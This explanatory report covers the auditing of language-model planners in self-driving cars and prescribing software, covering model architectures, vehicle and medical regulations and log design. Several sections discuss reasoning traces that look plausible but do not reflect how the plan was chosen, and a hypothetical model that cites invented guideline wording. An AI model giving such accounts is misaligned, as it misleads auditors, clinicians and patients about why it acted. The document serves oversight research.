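# Traceability and audit of language-model planners in driving and medicine

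## What a language-model planner is and what an audit asks of it

A language-model planner is a system in which a language model, or a model built on one, chooses what a vehicle, a robot or a clinical tool should do next. Developers of driving software turned to these models because earlier systems, which mostly imitated recorded human driving, lacked general knowledge about the world and coped badly with rare situations. Many of the newer models also write out reasons for their choices in ordinary language. An engineer, a doctor or an accident investigator can read these reasons without special tools, and may take them as the explanation of the choice.

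A car is approaching a crossing at 40 km/h. In one planning step, its model receives the latest camera frames, writes "a pedestrian is entering the crosswalk, so I will slow down", and outputs a trajectory, which is a list of positions for the car to follow over the next few seconds. The positions get closer together, so the car brakes. Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) open *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* with the quoted sentence as an example and find two claims in it: that the stated reason contributes to the manoeuvre, and that the pedestrian is a relevant cause of the slowing.

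In a medical pilot in Utah, software from Nolla Health evaluates symptoms and recommends acne medication without an in-person visit, according to KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) reports that physicians review the software's work in three stages. If a similar tool attached a rationale to each prescription, such as "mild acne on the face, patient not pregnant, therefore a retinoid cream at night," that rationale would contain the same two claims as the sentence about the pedestrian.

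### From input to action

A driving vision-language-action model, or VLA, takes camera images and outputs both text and a trajectory. NVIDIA's paper *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) describes one in enough detail to follow a step from end to end. Its inputs are images from several cameras and a short history of the car's motion. A vision encoder turns each image into tokens, the units a language model works on; an image of 448 by 280 pixels becomes 160 of them. The language model then generates text, called the reasoning trace or chain of thought, one token at a time. Next, the VLA outputs a trajectory of 64 future points, a tenth of a second apart, each with a position and a heading. The model takes about a tenth of a second to go from images to trajectory. The vehicle's low-level controllers then smooth the trajectory and carry it out.

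The plan, meaning the chosen course of action, has more than one level of detail. In driving, the top level is a manoeuvre stated in words and the bottom level is the trajectory. NVIDIA's annotators picked manoeuvres from a closed list of seven decisions about speed and eight about sideways position. Slowing for the pedestrian falls under "yield", which covers giving priority to particular road users; stopping for a red light is a separate entry. A clinical plan also has levels, from the choice of treatment down to the order with its drug, dose and duration. An auditor has to know which level a record describes, because a model can output one manoeuvre in words and a trajectory that performs another.

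Manalu and colleagues write the path from input to plan in two steps. Let *x* stand for everything the model receives (camera frames, motion history, any text input), *c* for the reasoning trace and *a* for the trajectory. The model draws the trace from one probability distribution and then the trajectory from another:

*c* ~ p(*c* | *x*), then *a* ~ p(*a* | *c*, *x*)

The second *x* is a problem because it lets the trajectory depend directly on the camera frames as well as on the text. The formula doesn't fix how much weight each gets, so a model that completely ignored its reasoning trace would still fit it.

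### Five ways of connecting text and plan

How much the text can matter depends partly on the wiring, and developers have wired these systems in quite different ways.

In one arrangement, a language model picks a manoeuvre and passes it as an instruction to a separate planner with its own view of the road. *Senna-2* (Song, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a version in which the language model receives a single front-camera frame, a navigation command and the current speed. It chooses one of four speed instructions and one of five direction instructions, which at the crossing would be "deceleration" and "go straight". An adapter converts this choice into numbers and adds the language model's final hidden states, the internal values from which it computes its words. The planner combines the result with features from several cameras and generates the trajectory. Because the planner has its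 own evidence about the road, it can depart from the instruction, and Song and colleagues designed their training method to keep the two systems in agreement.

A single model can also produce both the reasoning and the trajectory. *AutoVLA* (Zhou, Cai and colleagues, 2025) extends a language model's vocabulary with 2,048 action tokens, each of which stands for a short movement with a set forward distance, sideways distance and turn. The model writes its reasoning and then continues in the same stream with action tokens, which a lookup table converts into a trajectory. A language model generates each token from everything before it, so the written reasoning and the camera images are both inputs to every action token. In simple scenes, AutoVLA can write a short fixed template instead of reasoning, which leaves an auditor with a trajectory but no explanation.

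Alpamayo-R1 keeps the written reasoning but uses a second network to generate the trajectory. As the language model runs, it stores intermediate values for every token it has processed in a key-value cache, which the trajectory generator reads. The generator starts from random numbers and refines them, in ten steps by default, into a sequence of accelerations and curvatures that the system converts into positions. The cache covers the images and the motion history as well as the reasoning trace. Information about the pedestrian can therefore reach the generator through the written sentence, the image tokens, or both, and an auditor cannot tell which from the finished trajectory.

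The link between language and plan is much narrower in *ORION* (Fu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025). Its language model answers a series of questions about the scene and the right action, then emits one special planning token. The token's embedding, a list of numbers, steers a separate trajectory generator. The generator never receives the written answers as words. The answers can still influence it, because the model computes the planning token after writing them, but the token also depends on the scene features. The answers in a log are therefore text written before the plan, and they can affect it only in the compressed form of that embedding.

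Finally, a system can produce text and a plan side by side from shared features. *Textual Explanations for Automated Commentary Driving* (2023) describes an early example. One network extracts visual features, and a controller uses them to predict acceleration and change of course. A language generator writes an explanation using the controller's attention, which marks the parts of the image that the controller weighted most. The explanation does not feed back into the controls, so it cannot have caused the plan, but it may still be informative because it draws on the same features and on the controller's attention. The more recent *AutoMoT* (2026) places reasoning and action in one model with shared attention layers and runs them at different rates. The shared layers allow reasoning and action to influence each other. Because the rates differ, a reasoning trace may be older than the trajectory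 beside it, so an auditor would want timestamps for both.

Real products can mix these arrangements. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a vision-language model and a faster sensor encoder that both feed a decoder, which generates trajectories that a separate onboard layer then checks. If a vehicle is on fire ahead and the lanes around it are clear, the vision-language model can contribute a signal that prompts the car to turn around or take another route. This design runs in the company's commercial fleet, according to Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think*. A diagram in *ML at Waymo* by Tsui (2026), Waymo's head of machine-learning platform, lists rationales, text tokens, embeddings and driving actions. An auditor of such a car would need to know which of these the decoder reads. Other planners reason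 through predicted images or internal numerical states instead of text, so they produce no written reasoning to audit.

### Four questions for an auditor

An audit is an examination of a system's records, or of the system itself, by someone who must judge whether it behaved acceptably. The records form the log: inputs, model version, reasoning trace, plan, checks and outcome. A system has traceability if an investigator can reconstruct afterwards what it received, produced and did. With the log of the crossing in hand, the auditor may ask:

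- What happened?
- Were the stated reasons true? A reasoning trace is grounded if its claims about the scene or the patient are true and the input supports them.
- Did the plan do what the trace said the car would do? If so, the plan is consistent with the trace.
- Did the stated reasons produce the plan? A trace is faithful if it reflects the process that actually produced the plan, an idea that researchers have also defined formally.

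Suppose the log from the crossing is complete and gives the auditor good answers to three questions. The auditor can replay the camera frames, identify the model version, read the trace and see the brakes come on. The front camera clearly shows a pedestrian stepping onto the crossing. The trajectory slowed the car, as stated in the trace.

In another version of this event, a delivery van in front of the car had just started braking. The trajectory generator receives camera features directly, and it has learned from many hours of human driving to slow when the vehicle ahead brakes. The car would have slowed just as much if the pedestrian had stayed on the pavement, or if the sentence in the trace had been replaced by "the road is clear". The trace was true and the plan matched it, but the reason it gave did not cause the slowing. Nobody was harmed and the record looks faultless, but an auditor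 can't conclude from it that the car yields to pedestrians, because the car was responding to the van.

In a milder case, the pedestrian may have caused the slowing through the camera features. The trace then gives the right cause, although its text had no effect on the result. This is far less worrying for predicting what the car will do at the next crossing, but an engineer still could not change the car's driving by correcting its written reasoning.

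The prescription can go wrong in the same way. The patient's file confirms mild acne and no pregnancy, and the order is for the retinoid cream named in the rationale. But the model might have proposed that cream for every patient of the same age.

Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, point out that a model can generate fully consistent traces while computing the action along a path that bypasses them. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought*, see the core risk of descriptive reasoning as text that looks like reasoning when a separate planner or output network produced the action. The training data are another reason for caution. Zhou and colleagues had a larger model write the example explanations for AutoVLA and gave it the recorded driving action as a hint. This reduced nonsensical explanations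 and manual correction, but it also means that AutoVLA learned to give reasons from explanations generated with the action already given.

Neither better driving nor agreement between trace and trajectory shows that a trace is faithful. Foutter and colleagues distinguish reasoning that improves a model's performance from reasoning that reflects how the model chose, and a trace can do the first without the second. They also note that driving research has typically measured faithfulness by whether the trace agrees with the trajectory. A reader who sees the word "faithful" in a paper on driving models should therefore check whether the paper reports any test beyond consistency.

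### Which evidence bears on which question

Logs, which some legal texts require, help establish what happened. People or other models check grounding by comparing the trace with the sensor recording or the patient's file, and consistency by comparing the trace with the plan. Testing faithfulness usually requires an intervention, an experiment that changes one thing, such as the reasoning trace, holds the rest fixed and measures how the plan changes. In driving, researchers often express that change as a displacement error, the distance in metres between two trajectories, either averaged over all points or taken at the last one. Measurements inside the model can add evidence about how information moved through it. Training studies test whether developers can make traces more faithful, and investigations and field use show which of the four answers people need in practice.

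Interventions can also miss a real contribution from the text. *VLADriveBench* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026), which combines interventions with comparisons, warns that a strong visual signal may mask it. If a pedestrian fills the camera frame, the car may brake whatever the trace contains, even though the same trace would have changed the decision in fog. Comparisons can count against faithfulness but cannot establish it. Under the definition that Foutter and colleagues use, a faithful model's traces match the scene, are consistent from step to step and agree with the action. A mismatch on any of these points is therefore evidence that the trace did not produce the plan, but the auditor would also see a perfect match in the case of the van.

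## What vehicle and medical regulators require

Vehicle regulators mostly require records of events and sensor data, and a documented argument that the car is safe enough. None of the main vehicle rules requires a manufacturer to keep the text a model writes before it acts. Medical rules come closer to requiring reasons, because a clinician has to decide whether to follow a recommendation for a particular patient. But these rules mostly cover reasons a clinician can check, and a reason that is easy to check may not be the one that produced the recommendation.

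### The UN regulations on automated driving

On 24 June 2026 the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, part of the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), adopted the first global rules for automated driving systems. According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, manufacturers must run an audited safety management system, show that the driving system poses no unreasonable risk, monitor and report how it performs on the road, and fit a data recorder. The driving system must drive at least as well as a competent human driver.

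The forum adopted two texts because countries participate under two treaties. UN Regulation No. 185 falls under the 1958 Agreement, whose members recognise one another's vehicle approvals. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 falls under the 1998 Agreement, to which the United States belongs, and binds manufacturers only once a country writes it into national law. NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, describes the procedure in its notice *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026). Each member should start a national process to adopt some or all of the text, and a member that decides it cannot must explain why in writing.

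Regulation 185 is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) sent it to the treaty's members on 30 July 2026, and it counts as adopted after six months unless more than a fifth of them object. It therefore cannot take effect before the end of January 2027, although UN News reported that it would do so in about a month.

Japan's representative, who co-chairs the drafting group, told the forum in March 2026 that both draft regulations rely more on the safety management system, the safety case and in-service monitoring than on strict pass/fail criteria. UNECE's *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026) reproduces the session report. A safety management system is the set of procedures a company uses to find hazards, make someone responsible for each and check that the fixes work, from design until the last vehicle is taken out of service. In-service monitoring means that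 the manufacturer keeps collecting evidence after approval and reports it to the authorities.

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), by the law firm Sidley, contrasts this approach with a single performance threshold that every car would have to meet. For the crossing, a manufacturer might begin with the claim that the car poses no unreasonable risk to pedestrians at crossings within its approved operating conditions. It would then divide this into smaller claims that the cameras detect pedestrians in rain and at night, that the planner yields in time, and that the car stops safely if a camera fails. Each smaller claim needs its own evidence. UNECE's *Proposal for a new UN Global Technical Regulation* (2026) requires manufacturers to draw that evidence from virtual,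 track and real-world testing. An assessor can then challenge the evidence for any smaller claim or argue that the smaller claims together don't establish the main one.

This method can expose a bad reason without anyone reading a reasoning trace. For example, a car might slow because the van ahead is braking, while its trace gives a pedestrian as the reason. A test engineer could stage the same pedestrian crossing with and without the van. If the car slows only when the van is there, the claim that the planner yields to pedestrians fails. The method only works here if someone thinks to test without the van.

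A manufacturer needs to prove that its model's traces are faithful only if its safety case relies on them. For example, a company might argue that its car will yield in situations it has never encountered because the model reasons about who has priority, and offer thousands of sensible traces as evidence. An assessor should then expect proof that the traces are faithful. Without it, the traces show only that the model can write sensibly about priority.

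Authorities have not yet settled how much evidence they will expect in practice. UNECE's *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026) covers what evidence manufacturers should supply, but the UNECE forum will vote on it in March 2027 at the earliest.

### What the on-board recorder keeps

The recorder in these rules is the data storage system for automated driving, or DSSAD. TRL, a British transport research company, compares it to an aircraft's black box. UN Regulation No. 157, which has covered automated lane keeping since 2021, already required a DSSAD to record when the system switched on or off, asked the driver to take over, began an emergency manoeuvre or a stop of last resort, or detected a collision or a severe failure. Each entry contains an event code, a reason where one applies, and a time. "Reason" has a narrow meaning in that rule.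 For example, the recorder can note that the system switched off because the driver took the wheel.

The newer scheme, described in UNECE's *DSSAD guidance document*, adds more detail around serious events. The recorder continuously logs time-stamped events, including the activation and deactivation of a feature, departures from the conditions the system can handle, and fallback responses. When a triggering event such as a collision occurs, it also records a time series of the vehicle's motion and sensor data.

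Images are part of that second kind of data, but drafts had left open whether they were compulsory. UNECE's *ADS: Correction to the DSSAD annex* (April 2026) made them mandatory and set the window from 7 seconds before the triggering event to 7 seconds after it. In May, UNECE's amendments to the draft of Regulation 185 and to the global technical regulation both inserted the word "Mandatory" in the recorder table, and the latter also repeated the 7-second limits. The final version of Regulation 185 includes the change. GlobalAutoRegs, a service that tracks vehicle rules, identifies the adopted regulation as the draft plus a June document that incorporated the working party's modifications, including those to data recording.

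At 40 km/h a car covers about 78 metres in 7 seconds. If the car had hit a pedestrian at the crossing, the images would probably show an investigator when the pedestrian stepped off the kerb and whether a van was braking in front. The investigator could also check grounding by comparing the sentence "a pedestrian is entering the crosswalk" in the reasoning trace with a picture of the crosswalk, but only if the manufacturer had kept the sentence. Neither UNECE's guidance nor the amendments include the reasoning trace among their data elements. Images that show both a pedestrian and a van cannot show which of them made the car brake.

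The choice of trigger matters at least as much as the list of data to record. In the example, the car stopped properly and hit nobody. If no trigger fires, the recorder may hold little more than the time the automated system came on, and it will have no images of the faulty response to the pedestrian. TRL describes the difficulty as finding a dataset that explains near misses and emergency manoeuvres as well as collisions.

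Manufacturers have an interest in fewer triggers, but they also have a reasonable technical argument for them. OICA and CLEPA's *Time-series data-recording triggers for heavy vehicles* (2026), a paper from the international associations of vehicle makers and suppliers, objects to three triggers that heavy-vehicle recorders use: the vehicle's last stop, the activation of a safety system, and sudden deceleration. The associations consider all three unreliable signs of a crash, and sudden deceleration too sensitive a trigger for storage that must last several months. They prefer a detected collision, supplemented by an optional signal from the airbag system or by a new independent trigger. Their proposal would make crash data more reliable, but auditors would lose much of the data on hard braking that ended without contact, where a planner's unusual behavior may first appear.

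The recorder provisions in UNECE's *ADS guidance and interpretation document* require the data to be readily available through an electronic interface that follows a public standard, whether the manufacturer stores them in the car or elsewhere. An investigator should therefore not need the manufacturer's private software to read them. The vehicle's own display must also show when the automated feature was on or off, with limits on access to the exact times where data-protection law calls for them. That on-or-off entry, which contains no reasoning, is probably the most useful single item for liability because it can settle whether the person in the driving seat or the system was in control.

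### National vehicle rules

The European Union had its own approval rules for fully automated vehicles before the UN adopted its texts. Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426 combines performance requirements and tests with documentation from the manufacturer, an approach the European Commission justified by the complexity of the systems. The documentation must demonstrate that the system is free of unreasonable safety risks in the relevant scenarios and throughout its lifetime. The parent law also requires automated vehicles to carry event recorders. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* amended the approval rules in March 2026.

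In the United States, NHTSA collects crash reports under the third amended version of its Standing General Order, dated June 2025. Manufacturers and operators named in the order must report a crash on a public road if the automated system was engaged at any time in the 30 seconds before it. They have five days if the crash killed someone, sent someone to hospital, involved a pedestrian or cyclist, or set off an airbag. Less serious crashes of automated vehicles go into a monthly report if the damage passes a threshold. The company writes a short narrative of the crash as part of the report. In March 2026 NHTSA (2026) sought comments on continuing to collect these reports. After receiving fourteen, it asked for three more years of approval, with requirements streamlined to focus on safety-critical information.

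A company could draw on a reasoning trace when it writes that narrative, and a reader at NHTSA could not easily tell. A statement such as "The vehicle slowed for a pedestrian" might come from sensor data, an engineer's analysis or text the model generated. Researchers who compile such reports should be more cautious about statements of why the car acted than about statements of where it was and how fast it was travelling.

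Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, ministers may authorise a vehicle only if it can drive itself safely and legally. The safety principles they publish must aim for at least the standard of a careful and competent human driver. A company, called the authorised self-driving entity, takes responsibility for how the vehicle drives. The Act lets ministers set detailed duties to collect and share information, and makes it an offence for a company to withhold safety information from the authorities or give them false or misleading safety information. A company would therefore be taking a legal risk if it presented its model's traces as the true causes of the vehicle's driving while knowing that they were not. Much of the detail will come in secondary legislation, and the government has planned to have the full scheme working in the second half of 2027.

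China has a separate mandatory standard for the recorder, GB 44497-2024, which took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers data on the vehicle's state and motion, the automated system's operation, the driving environment, and the actions and state of the people on board. Like the UN rules, it concerns what the vehicle sensed and did. According to the session report in UNECE's proposal, China's delegate also described a national regulation that builds on the draft UN text with more detailed provisions.

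### The EU AI Act

The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, has the most explicit provisions on logs and explanations, but it treats a car and a clinical tool very differently. Its main duties apply to "high-risk" systems, which include some stand-alone systems whose uses are listed in Annex III, such as emergency patient triage. An AI system is also high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of one, covered by the product laws in Annex I, and those laws require an outside body to assess it. Software that informs treatment decisions usually qualifies because European device law requires such an assessment for its class.

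Annex I also lists vehicles, but in Section B, whose products Article 2 exempts from nearly all of the Act's direct requirements. Articles 107 and 109 require the Commission to take the Act's technical requirements into account when it writes new vehicle rules. The maker of a driving VLA therefore has no duty under the Act to keep the logs that the maker of a treatment planner must keep. Medical devices were in Section A when the Act passed, so its requirements apply to them directly. In December 2025 the Commission proposed moving them to Section B as well, in which case their logging duties would depend largely on future device rules.

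None of these duties applies yet. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for those embedded in regulated products.

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires a high-risk system to be technically able to record events automatically over its lifetime. These must include events relevant to identifying situations in which the system may become dangerous or change substantially, monitoring it after sale, and letting the organisation that uses it monitor its operation. The article sets minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, so a company that makes a treatment planner has to decide for itself which events are relevant.

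A company could reasonably conclude that Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires it to log the reasoning trace. In a model such as AutoVLA, the written reasoning is an input to every later token, so a log without it would omit part of the process. But a company could instead log only the patient's data, the software version and the final recommendation, and argue that these are enough to detect dangerous situations. The wording of Article 12 does not clearly rule that out.

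Articles 19 and 26 require the provider and the deployer (the hospital or practice that uses the system) to keep the logs under their control for a suitable period of at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. Six months is short for medicine, because liver damage from a drug or a missed cancer can take longer to come to light, and a complaint can take longer still. Article 18 requires the provider to keep the technical documentation for ten years. If a hospital keeps its logs only for the minimum period, an investigator who arrives after two years could find complete technical documentation but no log of what the system recommended for the patient. Medical-record law may fill part of this gap, since the order usually belongs in the patient's file, but the file need not include the model's inputs or version.

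The Act's provisions on explanation are instead meant to help people use the system properly. Article 13 requires enough transparency for deployers to interpret the output and use it appropriately. The instructions must describe the system's ability to provide information that helps to explain its output, but only "where applicable", so this provision does not require every system to have that ability. Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that a human overseer can interpret the output, disregard or reverse it, and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's answer too readily. A written rationale can help the overseer interpret the output, but if it is fluent and the overseer takes fluency for evidence, it can also make it harder to stay aware of that bias.

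Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives some people who face a decision based on a high-risk system the right to a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right covers most of the stand-alone uses in Annex III, but not systems that are high-risk only because they are medical devices. A patient given low priority by a triage system might be able to demand an explanation, but a patient who received the wrong cream because of such a device could not.

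European data-protection law may go further. The February 2025 ruling in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* concerned a customer who was refused a mobile-phone contract after an automated credit check. The EU's Court of Justice held that people subject to certain fully automated decisions may demand an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to their data, and that a formula alone is not enough. It suggested that it might be enough to tell the person how far the result would have changed if their personal data had been different.

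That suggestion is close to an intervention on a single input. For the acne prescription, it would mean telling the patient whether the software would still have chosen the retinoid cream if she had been ten years older. The answer comes from rerunning the system, so it doesn't depend on whether the model's written rationale is faithful. The ruling concerned credit scores, and courts haven't settled how it applies to a language model's treatment plan, but it is the clearest requirement in European law to explain the process itself.

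### What the FDA expects a clinician to be able to check

In the United States, whether a clinician can review the reasons for a recommendation helps to decide whether the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates the software at all. In 2016 Congress excluded some clinical decision support software from the legal definition of a medical device. The software has to meet all of these conditions:

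- It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, or a signal or pattern from a diagnostic test or similar instrument.
- It displays, analyses or prints medical information.
- It supports or provides recommendations to a health care professional.
- It enables that professional to "independently review the basis" for the recommendations, so that the professional does not rely primarily on them in deciding about an individual patient.

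Software fails the third condition if it recommends treatment directly to a patient or issues a prescription that no professional has seen. A tool that assesses a photograph of the patient's skin fails the first condition, however well it explains its assessment.

In its guidance on clinical decision support, revised in January 2026, the FDA explains how it interprets the conditions. It recommends that developers state the software's purpose, its intended users and patients, and the data it needs. They should also describe in plain language the logic or methods behind the recommendations, the data used to develop the software, and the results of clinical studies. The output should give the professional the relevant facts about the patient and show what is missing or uncertain. The exclusion does not suit software for emergencies, because someone who has to act within seconds has no time to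 review the output.

The FDA has traditionally expected clinical decision support software to offer several options, because a single recommendation looks more like an instruction. Under its 2026 revised guidance, the agency does not intend to enforce device requirements on software that gives one recommendation when only one is clinically appropriate, provided the software meets the other conditions. Mild acne usually has several suitable treatments, so a tool that named one cream for a doctor to approve would be a poor fit for that policy.

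Suppose a tool that met the conditions listed the retinoid cream among its options, gave mild acne and no pregnancy as its reasons, and linked to a treatment guideline. The doctor can check both facts in the patient's file and read the guideline. If everything agrees, she has good grounds to prescribe the cream. Her grounds would be just as good if the model had actually picked the cream because it does so for everyone of the patient's age. The FDA's condition concerns whether a professional can reach her own judgement, and a rationale can help her do that without being faithful to how the model chose.

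This protects the individual patient fairly well, but it is a weak way to find patterns. If the model favours one product for a reason that never appears in its rationales, each rationale may still be true and medically defensible, so a doctor who reviews them one at a time has nothing to object to. To detect this preference, someone would have to compare recommendations across many patients, or change a patient's details and run the model again. The description of methods and development data that the FDA requests gives a reviewer some idea of where to look, but a plain-language summary of a large language model's "logic" will be much less exact than a summary of a scoring rule with six inputs.

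Software that falls outside the exclusion is a device, and the FDA reviews a submission for most such devices before sale. In January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled device software, the agency recommends that developers describe the model and how they built it, the training and test data, performance in relevant groups of patients, the user interface and labelling, and any plan to monitor performance after sale. Such a submission is closer to a safety case than to an explanation of one of the software's recommendations. A manufacturer can also submit a predetermined change control plan, which describes planned modifications, the method for testing them and their likely effects. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those modifications without a new submission.

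Under change control, a manufacturer may lawfully update a model, so two patients with the same symptoms may receive different recommendations a month apart. If the record lacks the version number, an auditor would see this as inconsistency. Device manufacturers must also report deaths and serious injuries to which a device may have contributed, generally within 30 days of learning of them. Because these reports begin with harm to a patient, they miss poor choices that happened to do no damage, as a crash trigger does.

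### Outcomes or reasons

The case for regulating outcomes starts with the fact that designs vary. Siddartha Khastgir, in the University of Warwick's *First-ever global rules for automated vehicles announced at UN* (2026), welcomed the UN rules as technology-neutral. A rule that required reasoning traces could not be neutral, since some planners write no reasoning. Their developers would have to leave the market or attach a text generator. A generator that described the controls without influencing them would be easy to add and would satisfy the rule, but it would give the auditor no reliable evidence of what caused the vehicle's actions. GlobalAutoRegs reports that a Russian expert went further in the UN working party on automated vehicles, arguing that AI is software and therefore a design feature of the vehicle, for which regulators should not write design requirements.

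Regulators who base approval on outcomes also avoid rewarding developers for training models to write reasonable-looking traces, which could be easier than making the driving depend on the traces. Outcomes, such as whether the car stopped for a pedestrian, are harder to fake. ITU (2022), a data protocol from the UN's telecommunications agency, took this approach by recording the outputs of driving systems and the outcomes on the road, so that investigators could detect near misses afterwards.

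The argument for knowing a planner's reasons is strongest after a failure. An outcome record can show that the car failed to yield, but the manufacturer has to find the cause before it can fix it. If the planner had learned to brake when other vehicles do, more training on clear pictures of pedestrians might not help. In a UN working party discussion prompted by FIA's *Views on Artificial Intelligence* (2022), France's expert called transparency the basis for trust in AI and stressed the need to be able to check that such systems work properly. Crash statistics and test tracks also supply the least evidence about rare situations, which are the reason developers turned to language models. An assessor who knew what the model responded to would know which untested situations to worry about.

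This argument is stronger in medicine because of timing. A doctor who must decide about one patient this afternoon cannot wait for outcome statistics, and even with good statistics she cannot know whether this patient is an exception. She needs something she can compare with the patient's file. For approving vehicles, the outcome approach seems a better basis, because a regulator can require behaviour tests of every design, and a trace alone can't show that the next crossing will go well. The outcome approach is much weaker for diagnosis, which requires finding the actual cause. A regulator who only collected traces would find the cause only for planners whose traces are faithful. Requiring the system to be rerun with one thing changed, such as the van or the patient's age, would be a better way to find the cause and would also work for planners that write no text.

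UN negotiators have started to discuss the diagnostic problem. Japan summarised the views of governments and industry on end-to-end driving systems, in which one trained model handles everything from sensor input to driving. Respondents broadly agreed that the framework of Regulation 185 generally applies to these systems and that they should not be a special case, but they also recognised explainability and root-cause analysis as important, according to GlobalAutoRegs. Japan proposes to explore explainability as a basis for finding causes and correcting faults, and then to discuss whether the regulation or its guidance needs amending. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the drafting group has asked for authority to prepare at least two further rounds of amendments to both regulations, and a separate group plans to submit a reference document on AI in vehicles to the forum in June 2027.

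| Regime | Required record | Required explanation | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 185 | Time-stamped events; motion data, sensor data and images around a trigger | Safety case for the whole system | Adopted 24 June 2026; in force from end of January 2027 at the earliest |
| UN Global Technical Regulation 26 | Similar recorder data, once a country adopts the text | Safety case for the whole system | Adopted 24 June 2026; national processes follow |
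| EU approval of automated vehicles | Event recorder data | Manufacturer's documents showing no unreasonable risk | In force since 2022; amended March 2026 |
| US Standing General Order | Reports of qualifying crashes | Company's narrative of the crash | Current version from June 2025 |
| UK Automated Vehicles Act | Information duties, with details in secondary legislation | Evidence of safe and legal driving | Law since May 2024; full scheme planned for second half of 2027 |
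| China, GB 44497-2024 | Data on vehicle, automated system, surroundings and occupants | None for individual plans | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Automatic event logs, kept for at least six months | Information for interpreting outputs; a personal right to explanation for most Annex III uses | 2 December 2027 (stand-alone); 2 August 2028 (embedded in products) |
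| FDA, decision support outside device rules | No specific log | A basis for each recommendation that a professional can review | Guidance revised January 2026 |
| FDA, AI-enabled devices | Reports of deaths and serious injuries; documented changes | Description of the model, its data and its performance | Draft guidance January 2025 |

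## How a plan is logged and reconstructed

Vehicle and medical rules require various logs, but they mostly let developers decide how much to store about a single plan. Guidance on AI agents, meaning models that take actions as well as answer questions, is more specific. The 2026 Singapore Consensus, a statement of research priorities, has a companion report on managing the risks of agents. In it, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) define auditability as the ability of authorised people to reconstruct and verify what an agent decided and did. They want developers to log the agent's inputs, its calls to other software, its outputs, the outcomes and its reasoning trace, including any plans it rejected. They also want the organisation that deploys the agent to protect the log from tampering and monitor it for signs of trouble.

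### One planning step as a record

A useful record follows the order of events. The software notes the time and saves the input, or a reference to it if the input is large. It also saves the versions of the model and the prompt, the random seed (the number a computer uses to generate its "random" choices) and any documents it retrieved. It then records the reasoning trace, the available plans, the chosen plan, the safety checks, any human approval, the action and the outcome. The table gives one such record for the crossing and one for the acne prescription, with invented values.

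| Field | Crossing | Prescription |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 14:03:07.2 | 09:41:22 |
| Input | Six camera frames, by reference and hash; speed 40 km/h | Patient file, by reference and hash: age 24, mild facial acne, not pregnant |
| Model and prompt | Planner 4.2; prompt 17 | Prescriber 2.3; prompt 8 |
| Random seed | 58213 | 7741 |
| Retrieved sources | Map tile 8812, May version | Acne guideline, section 4 |
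| Reasoning trace | "A pedestrian is entering the crosswalk, so I will slow down" | "Mild acne on the face, patient not pregnant, therefore a retinoid cream at night" |
| Candidate plans | Yield; keep speed | Retinoid cream; benzoyl peroxide gel |
| Chosen plan | Yield, with all 64 trajectory points | Retinoid cream, nightly for 12 weeks |
| Safety checks | Predicted collision: none | Allergy, pregnancy, interactions: clear |
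| Human approval | None; automated driving active | Physician approved unchanged after 48 seconds |
| Action | Braking at 2.5 m/s² from 14:03:07.3 | Order sent to pharmacy at 09:44:05 |
| Outcome | 13 km/h at 14:03:10.3; no contact | Dispensed next day; skin irritation in week 3 |

The prompt needs its own version number because a developer can change a model's behaviour by editing the prompt alone. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) applies the same rule to document collections, tool definitions and safety policies. Without these version numbers, an investigator could identify the model that produced a plan but test it with different instructions, documents, tools or policies from those it used at the time.

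If a planner generates several candidate trajectories and scores each one, the log can store the scores. But a language model can also write that it considered changing lanes when no part of the system evaluated a lane change. The log should therefore separate alternatives the software scored from those the model only mentioned.

The outcome of a plan is usually known only after the rest of the record has been written. A driving planner that runs ten times a second replaces each trajectory long before the car has finished driving it, so an outcome such as "no contact" results from about thirty planning steps. In medicine, a side effect such as skin irritation can appear weeks after the prescription. The software should therefore store each outcome as a new record that points back to the earlier ones, so that nobody has to edit old entries.

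An invented case in *From "assistant" to "autonomous"* (Xu, 2026) shows why the list of retrieved sources matters. An 82-year-old who weighs 58 kg and has a serum creatinine of 1.7 mg/dL needs the anticoagulant apixaban. The prescribing information halves the usual dose of 5 mg twice a day for patients who meet at least two of three criteria: age 80 or more, weight 60 kg or less, and creatinine 1.5 mg/dL or more. This patient meets all three. The model reads the patient's details correctly but recommends the full dose and cites guideline wording that does not exist. A busy physician approves the dose, and the patient has a severe haemorrhage.

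If a model justified a dose by citing a guideline it had invented, an investigator with a list of the documents the system retrieved could quickly find that none of them contained the cited wording. Xu proposes that clinical logs include this list, the model version, the prompt, the exact output, an estimate of the model's confidence, what the clinician did, and how long the review took. Nobody has tested the proposal yet. Even with all of these items, the investigator would not know whether the invented guideline led the model to choose the dose or was made up to support it.

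### From records to a provenance graph

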